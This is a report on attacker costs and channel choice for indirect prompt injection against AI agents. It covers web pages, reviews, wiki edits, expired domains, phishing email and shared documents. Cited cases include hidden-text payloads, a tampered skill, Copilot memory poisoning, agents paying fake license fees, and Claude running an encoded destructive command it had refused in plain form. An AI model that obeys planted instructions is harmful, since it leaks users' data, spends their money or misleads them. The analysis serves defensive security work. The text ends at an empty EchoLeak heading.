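# Attacker cost and channel choice in indirect prompt injection against AI agents

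## What is an injection channel, and how can its cost be measured?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, to steer what the agent does. An agent here is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as mail, a browser or a command line. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and carries out plans that run over several actions. A bad input to a plain language model, which turns one input into one output, can at worst produce bad text, but an agent that reads the same input may send an email or run a command.

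Suppose a woman who buys parts for a manufacturer asks a typical AI office assistant to prepare her for a meeting with a supplier. The assistant searches her mailbox for the correspondence, opens a spreadsheet in a shared folder, looks the supplier up on the web, writes a one-page brief and emails it to two colleagues. Apart from her one-sentence request, almost everything the model read came from other people, and any of them could have planted an instruction for the assistant. The planted instruction is the *payload*, and the route by which it reaches the agent is the *channel*. Her request opened three channels: email, a shared document and the web.

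Some of these channels are harder for an attacker to use than others. Anyone who knows the buyer's address can send her an email. An attacker needs access to the folder to write in the spreadsheet. A web page is easy to put up, but the attacker can't be sure the assistant will visit it during this errand.

### One text for data and commands

A language model usually receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool outputs as a single sequence of text, and it generates a continuation of the whole sequence. Developers mark off the parts and train the model to weigh them differently. But the markers are also text, and the model's trained tendency to follow them can fail.

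*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work on malicious prompts had assumed that the user typed them. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing a retrieved page to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built for the purpose. In one case, the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser followed instructions on an open web page that the user could not see. This is an example of *hidden text*, which the agent receives but a person viewing the page or document does not see.

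Vulnerability databases classify prompt injection with the injection flaws found in older software. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry on the EchoLeak flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, gives the standard definition: a product builds a command partly from outside input and fails to neutralize the special elements in it. This definition only partly fits prompt injection, because English has no list of dangerous characters to strip out. In a database query, the special elements are things like quotation marks, and a programmer can remove them or keep the outside input in a separate slot.

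*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only part of the text to summarize if she has asked for a summary. Because the sentence alone does not show which case applies, Chang and colleagues classify an injection by its payload together with the user's task and the system's policies.

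### From payload to profit

Five things have to happen before the attacker gains anything. The attacker has to write a payload, place it in a channel and get an agent to read it. The agent then has to follow the payload's instructions and complete an action that benefits the attacker.

Writing a payload can take little effort. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker might only need to name a goal, because the model could supply the persuasion or follow-up searches itself, but this was a qualitative impression they did not measure. Some payloads take more work. In one of six publicly documented attacks that Chang and colleagues examined, the payload was in a PDF of set-up instructions that the user had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to follow. Claude rejected a destructive command when it was written plainly but carried out an encoded version of it.

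A planted payload does nothing until a task brings it into the model's context. The attacker's email may sit in the buyer's mailbox for months if none of her requests gives the assistant a reason to open it. Even if the agent follows the injected instructions, the attack can still fail because the agent lacks the right tool, runs into a permission limit or asks for a confirmation that the user refuses.

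What the agent is able and allowed to do, its *privilege*, limits what a successful attack is worth. An assistant that can only summarize can mislead its user, but one that also reads private files and sends messages can leak those files. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of a familiar pattern, in which planted instructions make the system fetch private data and write it into the address of a link to the attacker's server.

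The steps can also repeat within one attack. In another of the six cases, a web page led Devin, a coding agent, to put its files on a local server and visit a second page. The second page led it to open that server to the internet and pass on the address. This kind of attack requires the attacker to place two payloads and the agent to read and obey both.

### Push, pull and trust labels

Greshake and colleagues divided the ways of delivering a payload into passive and active ones. In a passive, or *pull*, channel, the agent has to find the content itself, such as a web page returned by a search or code that a tool imports from a public repository. In an active, or *push*, channel, the attacker sends the content to a chosen target, for example by email. Push lets the attacker choose the victims but adds a cost for each one. With pull, the attacker prepares the content once but can't choose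 who encounters it. Shared documents can work either way, since the attacker can send the target a new file or alter one already in the target's folder. Greshake and colleagues also describe a route in which the attacker tricks the user into copying text from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot.

Where a payload arrives also affects how the system treats it. A *trust label* is the status, trusted or untrusted, that a system's policy gives to a source. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an email assistant treats mail from inside the organization as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted, even when both contain the same instruction. A trusted label does not guarantee that the text is safe, because a colleague may be malicious or someone may have taken over their account.

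An attacker needs more effort to reach an assistant as a trusted source than as an untrusted one. An outsider can reach the buyer's assistant as an untrusted source by sending an email. To reach it as a trusted source, the outsider has to hijack an internal account, recruit an insider or tamper with a resource the organization already relies on. The payload then avoids any restrictions the system places only on untrusted sources.

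Attackers can sometimes get their text treated as trusted with little effort. One of the six cases involved a "skill", a packaged set of instructions that a user installs for an agent. The attack added a command in invisible characters to a legitimate skill on security practices, taken from a collection that OpenAI curates. Users who installed the altered copy had accepted it as trusted, and Claude loaded the hidden command along with the rest. In another case, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein contained the payload. Copilot summarized the document as requested, then asked whether the summary had helped, and either answer from the user caused it to store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory. Chang and colleagues warn that a stored rule like this may later enter the context as trusted guidance, whatever its origin. The attacker would then have gained a trusted position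 with only the effort needed to plant untrusted content.

Chang and colleagues chose these demonstrations for their variety. Five of the six payloads came from untrusted sources and five were in plain view, but these counts don't show how often attackers use untrusted sources or leave payloads in plain view.

### What a success costs

Security researchers already have a simple way to reason about whether an attack pays. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, adapt a toy model from earlier work:

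value = (profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost to find the flaw and develop the exploit)

Their paper concerns criminals who use language models as tools, whereas injection makes the model the target, but the same calculation applies. An attacker can increase profit by earning more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less beforehand. Carlini and colleagues use this calculation to explain why criminals prefer to attack popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so the smaller program is seldom worth attacking. The calculation also explains ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Attackers can earn well from nearly anyone who stores data, and a market for ready-made tools keeps the cost of collecting low.

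To compare channels, this report adds its own extension to the model. The extension accounts for the separate conditions that determine how many people are affected, and it distinguishes costs that grow with the number of targets from costs that do not.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | exposure: the number of agent tasks in which the payload could be read |
| r | read rate: the share of those tasks in which the payload enters the agent's context |
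| q | attack success rate: the share of runs in which an agent that has read the payload completes the attacker's action |
| v | value of one success to the attacker, after the expense of turning it into money |
| F | fixed cost: what the attacker spends once, whatever the number of targets |
| c | cost per target: what the attacker spends on each further unit of exposure |

The expected number of successes is N·r·q, and total spending is F + N·c. It follows that

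net gain = N·r·q·v − F − N·c

cost per success = (F + N·c) / (N·r·q)

The attack pays when v is larger than the cost per success.

Suppose an attacker spends $200 on writing and testing a payload, then emails it to 10,000 people at one cent each, and each email could come up in one agent task. Agents read the email in 20% of those tasks, and 1% of the agents that read it complete the action. The attacker can expect 20 successes for $300, or $15 each. With ten times as many emails, the cost per success falls to $6. It can never fall below $5, or c/(r·q), because the fixed cost is spread over more emails as N grows but the cost of sending each one remains. If a success is worth $50, each email brings in ten cents on average and costs one cent, so the attacker can expect to break even after about 2,200 emails. In general, the break-even point is N = F/(r·q·v − c), provided that r·q·v exceeds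 c. If it is less than c, every further email adds to the expected loss.

For a web page, c is close to zero, so the cost per success is about F/(N·r·q). This cost halves each time exposure doubles, with no lower limit. However, the attacker cannot make more people send their agents searching, whereas they can always send more email.

In both formulas r and q appear only as a product. Having ten times as many agents read a payload is therefore worth exactly as much as having agents obey it ten times as often, and a channel with a poor success rate can still be the cheaper one. A test that reports only q leaves out how many agents read the payload. Obtaining the value v can also cost money, since an attacker who steals a mailbox by injection has to pay to search it before the theft earns anything. Carlini and colleagues priced a search for secrets through the half-million emails of the Enron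 corpus, a public collection from the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50. The most cost-efficient language models cost roughly $60 to $100 and found about twice as many passwords, which made them the better buy once a password was worth more than 40 cents.

The formulas assume that a failed attempt costs the attacker no more than c. Carlini and colleagues reason similarly that if a tenth of attempts fail, the attack loses a tenth of its value. This holds when nobody notices the failures. But if the buyer's assistant tells her that an email contained instructions aimed at it, she may report the email, and the vendor may block the payload for every customer at once. The formulas also treat F and q as independent, although an attacker can spend more on testing to raise the success rate.

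Average success rates also hide the fact that successes tend to cluster. If an attacker sends ten thousand copies of one payload to users of one product, nearly all may work or nearly all may fail. The number of attempts needed for a success also varies by chance. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) estimates that an attacker needs about 1/p prompts for near-certain success, where p is the chance that one attempt works. This estimate is too low. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, but if the attempts are independent and p is small, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has only about a 63% chance of any success. A 95% chance requires about three times as many attempts.

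### Costs that money does not capture

Carlini and colleagues assume that an attacker can exchange time for money, which they admit is a simplification. Other costs are even harder to convert. An attacker may need *skill* to write a payload that gets past a filter, or *access* to a folder that no outsider can buy into. A payload aimed at the buyer works better if its author has *knowledge of the target*, such as which assistant she uses and what she is likely to ask it. Attackers also face the *risk of being traced*, because sending accounts, web hosts and payments all leave records. A criminal within reach of the police will weigh that risk differently from one who is not.

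Greshake and colleagues thought most of these costs were low. They wrote that prompt injection takes less technical skill and less money than earlier attacks on machine-learning models, such as planting a backdoor during training, and that it requires almost no knowledge of the model. But they were comparing it with unusually demanding attacks, and they gave no cost figures for either.

The nearest thing to a standard measure is a scale that the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, is the current version, 4.0, from a non-profit body that supports incident-response teams. Part of the score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and several of its ratings correspond to costs of injection:

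- **Attack complexity** is high if the attacker must get around a security measure or obtain a secret specific to the target. FIRST expressly leaves out how much time or how many attempts the attack takes.
- **Attack requirements** cover circumstances that the attacker does not control, such as a race between two processes, and that may force several attempts against one target. An injection that works one time in ten arguably belongs here.
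- **Privileges required** records what access the attacker must already have. How the attacker came by it is out of scope, and an account that anyone can open generally does not count.
- **User interaction** records whether another person has to take part. Version 4.0 separates passive participation, such as visiting an altered page, from active steps such as importing a file. Earlier versions, as Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains, only distinguished none from some.

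So the score includes the access an attack needs, but not what that access costs to get. It leaves out knowledge, because FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker already knows the flaw perfectly and the target system well. It also leaves out the chance of getting caught and the attacker's skill, though a rival method from OWASP, a software security non-profit, does count skill. The review *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares the two methods and suggests that skill may no longer be much of an obstacle, now that ready-made exploits and language models are easy to get. It treats the resources an attack requires as more important, and says that both methods include them.

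Microsoft rated EchoLeak under the older CVSS version 3.1 as having low complexity and needing no privileges or user interaction, the easiest value in each case, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). High complexity in that version would have meant "some measurable amount of effort" in preparation or execution, in the wording that CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* reproduces. Microsoft's overall score was 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to Aqua Security. Their ratings for ease of attack are identical, so the gap comes entirely from how much damage each expected. Despite the easy ratings, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2025, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows.

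Some researchers nevertheless use these ratings to compare routes of attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) maps how an attacker might tamper with a medical assistant's advice, including through indirect prompt injection, and gives each step the exploitability rating of a similar published flaw. The resulting ranking by ease is useful to a hospital deciding what to fix first, but it can't provide a cost per success. The ratings have only a few categories, so two channels may get the same ratings even if an attacker needs ten emails to succeed through one and ten thousand page visits through the other.

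## What does it cost to plant instructions on a web page?

When the buyer's assistant looks up her supplier, it may read the supplier's own site, a trade marketplace listing, customer reviews and an encyclopedia article. An attacker has at least six ways to get a payload into what it reads: setting up a new site, imitating an existing one, posting on someone else's site, editing a wiki, buying a lapsed web address that others still link to, or breaking into a site. Many kinds of agent read such pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists browsing agents that navigate sites, search features in chatbots, and narrow tools, such as those that extract product data from shop listings.

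| Way in | Price | Access needed | Likely lifetime | Risk of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own site | Domain fee and hosting | None | As long as the attacker pays | Low until someone complains |
| Look-alike domain | Domain fee and hosting | None | Until the imitated company notices | Higher, since that company has a reason to complain |
| Comment, review or listing | Often nothing, sometimes a purchase or a seller's fee | An ordinary account | Until a moderator deletes it | Depends on the platform |
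| Wiki edit | Nothing but time | Often none | Minutes to days | High |
| Expired domain | Domain fee, or more if a reseller holds the name | None | As long as the attacker pays | Low |
| Break-in at a trusted site | Unknown | A stolen login or a flaw in the site | Until the owner notices | High, with a chance of a police investigation |

The price of planting instructions on a site does not rise with how much the site is trusted. A wiki edit is free and can appear on one of the most trusted sites on the web. However, it may last only minutes, while a new, untrusted site can stay up for years. Researchers have measured the prices of expired domains and how long wiki edits last. The other entries are based on a few documented cases and on reasoning from how such sites work.

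### Sites the attacker owns

An attacker who registers a new domain controls everything on the site, including any hidden text, and needs nobody's permission. Getting agents to visit is harder and depends largely on search ranking.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found in 2026. One used a site made to look like documentation for a fake Python library called requests-secure-v2. The operator had filled the page's code with terms that a programmer might search for when an installation fails. Zscaler found the page among the top results for the library's name, though few other pages probably competed for an invented name.

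A person who opened the page saw developer documentation and an offer to sell an access key. An agent also received text that the operator had placed outside the visible part of the page, and structured metadata of the kind search engines use to interpret a site. The hidden text and the metadata both presented a $3.00 developer license as the way to fix an error. The page had a link for paying by card, and code that would send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the operator's wallet and then display a fake key. Zscaler suspects that agents may give structured metadata more weight than ordinary page text, but notes that this varies by agent.

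The page also tried to cheat human programmers, so the operator could have recovered the cost of the site even if no agent ever paid. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each pointing to a site of this kind. According to the security news outlet SC Media, the other sites asked agents for small payments under pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. SC Media also notes that the payment code is heavily commented, as is typical of AI-generated code, which suggests that the operator spent little time writing it.

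The payments are so small that even a cheap site needs a fair number of victims to cover its cost. Suppose a domain and its hosting cost $20 a year. Ten sites then cost $200, and the operator needs 67 payments of $3 to recover that, before counting labor. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low amounts may be deliberate. A payment of $1 to $5 is unlikely to set off a fraud alert or worry the user, and it fits within the spending limits people typically give an agent. If he is right, the operator accepted a lower value per success (v) in exchange for a higher success rate (q).

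The other campaign used a look-alike domain. DeBank is a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings at debank.com, and the attacker registered the same name under ".auction". The site's metadata falsely listed debank.com as its publisher. In hidden text, the attacker told language models to treat the site as the official DeBank address, to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login", and to avoid mentioning the word "Auction".

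This site contained no request for payment. Its hidden text was meant to get an agent to vouch for the address, and a user who followed that recommendation would have landed on a site the attacker controlled. Zscaler does not show what the attacker would have earned from such a visit. A look-alike domain costs the same to register as any other new domain, but the company it imitates can ask the registrar or the host to take it down.

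### What the Zscaler tests show

Zscaler built its own agent with a browser and a payment tool, and tested it on the fake library page with 26 language models. The tests ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. The agent made the payment when running on four of the models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

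About 15% of the models failed (four of 26), but that share isn't the attack success rate q. People don't use the 26 models equally often, and two of the four that failed are Llama models that Meta released in 2024. Zscaler also doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so one that passed might still pay on one try in twenty, and one that failed might usually refuse.

The set-up also favored the attacker. Zscaler told the agent to operate independently and removed its spending limit to measure the largest possible exposure. The company doesn't mention requiring a person to approve payments. A $2 limit or a requirement for user approval would have stopped some of these payments, whichever model the agent used. Zscaler sells products that detect such pages, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. It describes the results as evidence of "measurable real-world impact", although a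 sandbox test can show that a model will make a payment but not that anyone lost money.

To test the DeBank imitation, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which addresses they would trust. No model accepted the fake when the genuine site was among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared with other web sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. Zscaler combines these into a total of two failures in 26, although they happened under different conditions, and names only one failing model for each. A search for DeBank would normally return the genuine site too, so the condition in which every model passed is probably the most realistic.

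There is no good evidence that any agent made a real payment. The wallet on the fake library page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier schemes. SC Media also reports that none of the payments matched the requested 0.0012 ether. Some agents or programmers may have paid by card, which would not appear in the wallet's public record.

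Zscaler's own account does not report that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that they did.

### Posts and edits on other people's sites

An attacker can avoid having to attract visitors by writing on a site that already has them. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which introduces the StakeBench test of shopping agents, lists what an outsider could plausibly control in an online shop: product reviews, their ratings, and product information supplied by sellers. It rules out changes to the shop's internal systems, payment system or login process. Posting a review may take only a free account, but some shops accept reviews only from customers, so a review there costs as much as the cheapest product.

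An agent is likely to read a payload planted in a customer review while it compares products, because reviews are relevant to that task. But the attacker gets only a text field, and the shop decides how to display the review, may strip unusual formatting, and can delete the review along with the account.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes injections from misleading content in product reviews. A review that tells the agent to ignore the user's budget and buy $2,000 headphones is an attack on the agent. Flattering reviews that promote the second-best headphones in the user's price range are misleading content, which could also fool a human shopper. Both kinds cost the same to post, so an attacker with a free account can try whichever works better.

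Wikis let outsiders change the main text of a page. The best evidence on how long such a change lasts comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether an outsider could slip material into the text and image collections that developers use to train models. Wikipedia is a common source of that text.

Carlini and Jagielski's team measured how quickly Wikipedia editors revert edits. They used existing edits because they thought making their own would be unethical. They searched all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments containing phrases that editors use when they undo someone's work. They assumed that each matching edit undid the one immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. Editors undid about half of the reverted edits within five minutes, but about 35% lasted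 more than half an hour, 32% more than an hour and 10% more than a day. The average was 2.5 hours, which is rather low if a tenth of the edits lasted more than a day, so all these figures are best read as approximate.

The method tends to underestimate lifetimes. If the bad edit came earlier than the one immediately before the reversion, the measured time is too short, as the team acknowledges. An edit that nobody undid isn't counted. On the other hand, a visible instruction addressed to AI agents would look odd to any editor who saw it, and editors might remove it faster than a subtly wrong date.

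These lifetimes also apply to agents that read the live Wikipedia. If agents open an article ten times an hour, a planted edit that lasts five minutes reaches fewer than one agent on average, while one that lasts a day reaches 240. Most of the exposure therefore comes from the few edits that last, and an attacker would do better to choose neglected articles than popular ones that many editors watch. Repeating the edit costs little money, but Wikipedia can limit the rate of edits or ban the attacker's IP address.

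Some systems read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. Wikipedia publishes a full snapshot twice a month, using a program that copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could usually predict when the program would reach a given article to within about half an hour. An attacker has to make the edit before then, but late enough that editors are unlikely to undo it first. Once copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor undoes it minutes later.

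"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker who times edits to land just before a Wikipedia snapshot could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for the other languages examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The paper says bans and rate limits would probably keep anyone from reaching these totals in practice. But an attacker targeting an agent may need only one well-chosen article. If a company's assistant searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, a payload caught in the snapshot stays readable until the company replaces the copy, so a free edit that was live for a few minutes could remain exposed to the assistant for weeks or months.

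### Expired domains

The same paper gives the only measured prices. Many image datasets for training are lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses one has to download the images themselves. If a listed domain expires, whoever buys it decides what later users download from it.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten collections twice, in May and August 2022, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar had it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, because buying those is often slow and expensive. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its roughly 408 million images, at about 0.15 cents each.

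Such a small share matters in training. In one experiment, the team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection. The model they trained on it put a chosen image in the wrong category, as intended, 60% of the time. None of this transfers to agents, because an attacker who targets an agent needs one page that the agent opens during a task, whereas someone poisoning training data wants many examples and can wait for months.

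The prices also apply to attacks on agents, since registrars sell the same names to anyone, but $60 is closer to a minimum than to a typical price. The team ranked domains by the number of images per dollar. An attacker targeting agents would want a name that still appears in search results or that respected pages still link to. Speculators look for the same qualities, so the best names are more likely to be in the expensive group that the study left out.

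The researchers bought six expired domains for each collection and logged requests for a year to see whether anyone still visited. About 15 million requests arrived every month. Some 77% carried the signature of a popular program for downloading image collections, so the count can't be used to estimate how often agents would visit. It does show that traffic can continue long after the owner has gone. The researchers also put a notice on each domain's front page offering to return the name to its previous owner. Nobody accepted, so an attacker could have kept the names by paying the annual fee.

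The team also checked two of the collections for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way. It found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a criminal campaign, reported in 2022, that used the lapsed domain of an analytics service discontinued in 2014. Online shops had never removed the service's code from their pages, so attackers who registered the domain could run their own code on more than 40 shops and steal customers' card details without breaking into any of them. Attackers could use the same method to deliver instructions to an agent that visits one of those shops. The paper proposes that sites refuse content from newly registered domains, which would also block a lapsed domain that has just been sold. An attacker could get around that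 by holding the domain for a while before using it, but would have to pay another renewal fee.

### Break-ins and the price of a trusted page

Breaking into a site gives an attacker the most control, but none of this research measures what it costs. The cost depends on whether the site has a known flaw, whether an employee's password is already for sale, and how well the owner watches for changes. Breaking in also carries a greater risk of prosecution than posting a review.

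Even brief access can have enormous reach. In April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, had lost an estimated $136 billion in market value (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). The attackers needed only one account, but it belonged to an organization that traders trusted.

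A security policy may treat a payload planted by breaking into a site and a payload posted in a free review as coming from the same source. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* assumes that website owners are trustworthy, because attacking their own users would damage their reputation. It also assumes that attacks come from sellers and reviewers on the owner's site. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they mean a page with a trustworthy owner can still contain text from anyone with an account.

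Suppose the buyer's company lets her assistant act on information from a well-known trade marketplace and labels the marketplace's whole domain as trusted. An attacker could exploit that label by breaking into the marketplace, or by opening a seller's account and putting the payload in a product description. Breaking in would give the attacker more power, because they could change any page, including the payment links. But if the attacker needs only the label, the product description is enough. Getting text labeled as trusted is therefore only as hard as posting it wherever on the site outsiders can most easily write.

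### One post, many trading agents

Posts are especially cheap for an attacker when many agents follow the same source. Wang and Saxena studied agents that trade shares using market data and news. The attacker in their study has only a public account on a platform such as X and hopes the agents' news feeds will pick up a post.

The agent in their main tests is a short program built around the model GPT-4o-mini. It receives prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and a batch of news, and decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much. The researchers added one false or manipulative item to the news and compared the agent's decision with the one it made without that item. They counted any change in action or quantity as a successful attack. As a check, they ran the agent 150 times with no attack, and its decisions never changed.

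Across 15 US stocks, false or slanted information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. Text containing instructions for the agent changed it 14% of the time, or 16% excluding a group of attacks on tools that this agent doesn't have. Two short false reports, about a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation, succeeded on every stock in every run. A false report contains no instructions, so the 62% figure measures deception rather than the success rate of prompt injection. Delivery costs the same for both, however, because either can arrive in a single post.

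Wang and Saxena summarize the economics in a table that mixes measurements with estimates. Separated by their basis, the main figures are these:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one post | Negligible | Assumed |
| Writing it with a language model | Under $0.01 | Estimated |
| Reaching one more agent on the same feed | $0 | Follows from the shared feed |
| Value of the trades caused per agent | About $16,000 | Measured in a simulation with past prices |
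| Value of the trades caused across N agents | N × $16,000 | Extrapolated |
| Effect on the price each agent pays or gets | $5 to $20 | Estimated for a thinly traded stock |
| Profit from trading ahead of N agents | N × $10 | Extrapolated |

The $16,000 figure comes from a simulation that replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. Each account held $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000, and a false report led the agent to invest about 80% of the total. The amount depends on how much money the owner entrusts to the agent. The shares stay in the victim's account, so the $16,000 is not the attacker's profit.

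A single false report changed the final value of the account by an average of only $30 when the news was good and $125 when it was bad. A repeated campaign had a larger effect, though not always a harmful one. With false good news, the accounts ended an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, with results ranging from a loss of $698 on Apple to a gain of $4,904 on the chipmaker Micron. The attacker chooses which way the agent trades, but the market determines whether the trade makes money. Wang and Saxena point this out elsewhere in the paper, although the table describes the victim's profit or loss as set by the attacker.

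To profit, the attacker has to trade before the agents move the price. The estimate of $10 per agent uses a rough formula for how far an order moves the price of a thinly traded stock, but the six stocks in the simulation belong to medium-sized and large companies, whose prices would move less. Trading ahead of the agents also takes capital and a brokerage account, which the study's attacker doesn't have. Wang and Saxena don't say how many agents would have to follow a feed to make the scheme worthwhile for an attacker who has both.

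Multiplying by N also assumes that every agent on the feed reads the post and reacts the same way, but the study's results suggest that many would not. A fake panel of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. In a test on five stocks, agents that already owned the shares never changed their decisions, because they were about to sell anyway. When the researchers placed their 12 strongest false reports among ordinary headlines, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46% to 72% of trials. Attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against one multi-agent system, in which three analysts report to an agent that combines their views before a trader acts. The total for N agents should therefore be N·r·q × $16,000, which is smaller than the figure in the table.

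The read rate r is the larger unknown, because the researchers put the false item into the agent's news themselves. In their tests, it still worked on three stocks when mixed with up to 240 other headlines. But a real feed may select only a few headlines for each stock, and a post from a new account with no followers may never be among them. An attacker might have to build up an account or buy an established one, and the table doesn't include a price for either.

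Reaching another agent costs nothing extra only if it trades the same stock. When the researchers used a report about one company against an agent deciding on another, it worked 7% of the time, so an attacker needs a separate post for each stock. Writing more posts is cheap, but the risk of being traced may be a greater deterrent. Regulators already treat false posts of this kind as market manipulation, and an attacker who wants to profit from them has to trade through a brokerage account that can be traced to a real person.

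## What does it cost to send hidden text in an email, invitation or shared document?

Unlike a web page, an email, calendar invitation or shared document lets an attacker send hidden text directly to a chosen victim. To reach the buyer's assistant, an outsider needs only her email address, which she gives to every supplier. Sending the same text to a hundred of her colleagues requires a list of addresses and costs almost nothing extra.

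### The economics of bulk mail

Spammers have always relied on cheap sending. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how well spamming pays by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in emails Storm was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over about five weeks in spring 2008, they followed some 470 million emails in three campaigns. One advertised an online pharmacy, and the other two used a fake electronic postcard to get people to install Storm's own malware.

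| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 23.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Completed | 28 attempted purchases | 316 installations | 225 installations |
| Delivery cost per completion | $993 | $21 | $14 |

The last row uses a delivery price of $80 per million emails, slightly more than the estimate Kanich and colleagues cite for spammers for hire. At that price, and with an average purchase of nearly $100, anyone who hired Storm to advertise the pharmacy would have lost money. The researchers calculated that a hired campaign would break even only if delivery were 20 times cheaper, and they suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The postcard campaigns look more promising, since $14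 to $21 may be a fair price for control of someone's computer.

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their conversion rates in other settings, and attacks on agents differ in ways that matter. Their rates describe people who had to notice the email, believe it, click, and then buy or install something. The recipient of a hidden payload only has to give her assistant a task that leads it to read the email. However, a payload works only on recipients who have an agent, and perhaps only on users of one product, whereas a spammer can sell pills to anyone. If one recipient in ten uses that product, the attacker pays for ten emails to reach one possible victim.

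The price per email is also misleading because so little spam reached the inbox. In the researchers' Gmail test accounts, only 0.00683% of the pharmacy emails did, or about 68 in every million. At $80 per million, each delivered email cost about $1.17, roughly 15,000 times the price of sending one. The figure comes from a single campaign in 2008 and would be different today. But it suggests that an attacker targeting an assistant that skips the spam folder might do better sending a few careful emails from an ordinary account than millions through a network like Storm.

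Attackers who already send phishing emails can add hidden instructions for an AI assistant at almost no extra cost. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, has found phishing emails that contain hidden instructions and are meant to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant. Such an email can succeed by manipulating either one, and the attacker pays to send it only once.

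### Hiding text from the reader

A mail program displays an email's colors, font sizes and layout, but software that prepares the email for a language model often extracts only the characters. White text on a white background, tiny text or text placed outside the visible area may therefore reach the model as ordinary text. An attacker can also hide text for free in parts of a document where readers seldom look, such as comments, hidden spreadsheet rows and file properties.

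Whether text counts as hidden depends on how a person views it. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a browser doesn't display a comment in a web page's code, but anyone reading the code can see it. By their definition, a scrambled string in the middle of a page is visible even though no reader could understand it.

Hiding a payload helps only if a person is likely to look at the message containing it. If the buyer asks her assistant to summarize 40 unread emails, she may never open the one with the payload. An attacker can also leave the text in plain view and word it as an ordinary request to the recipient, as the best-known email attack on an AI assistant did.

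### EchoLeak

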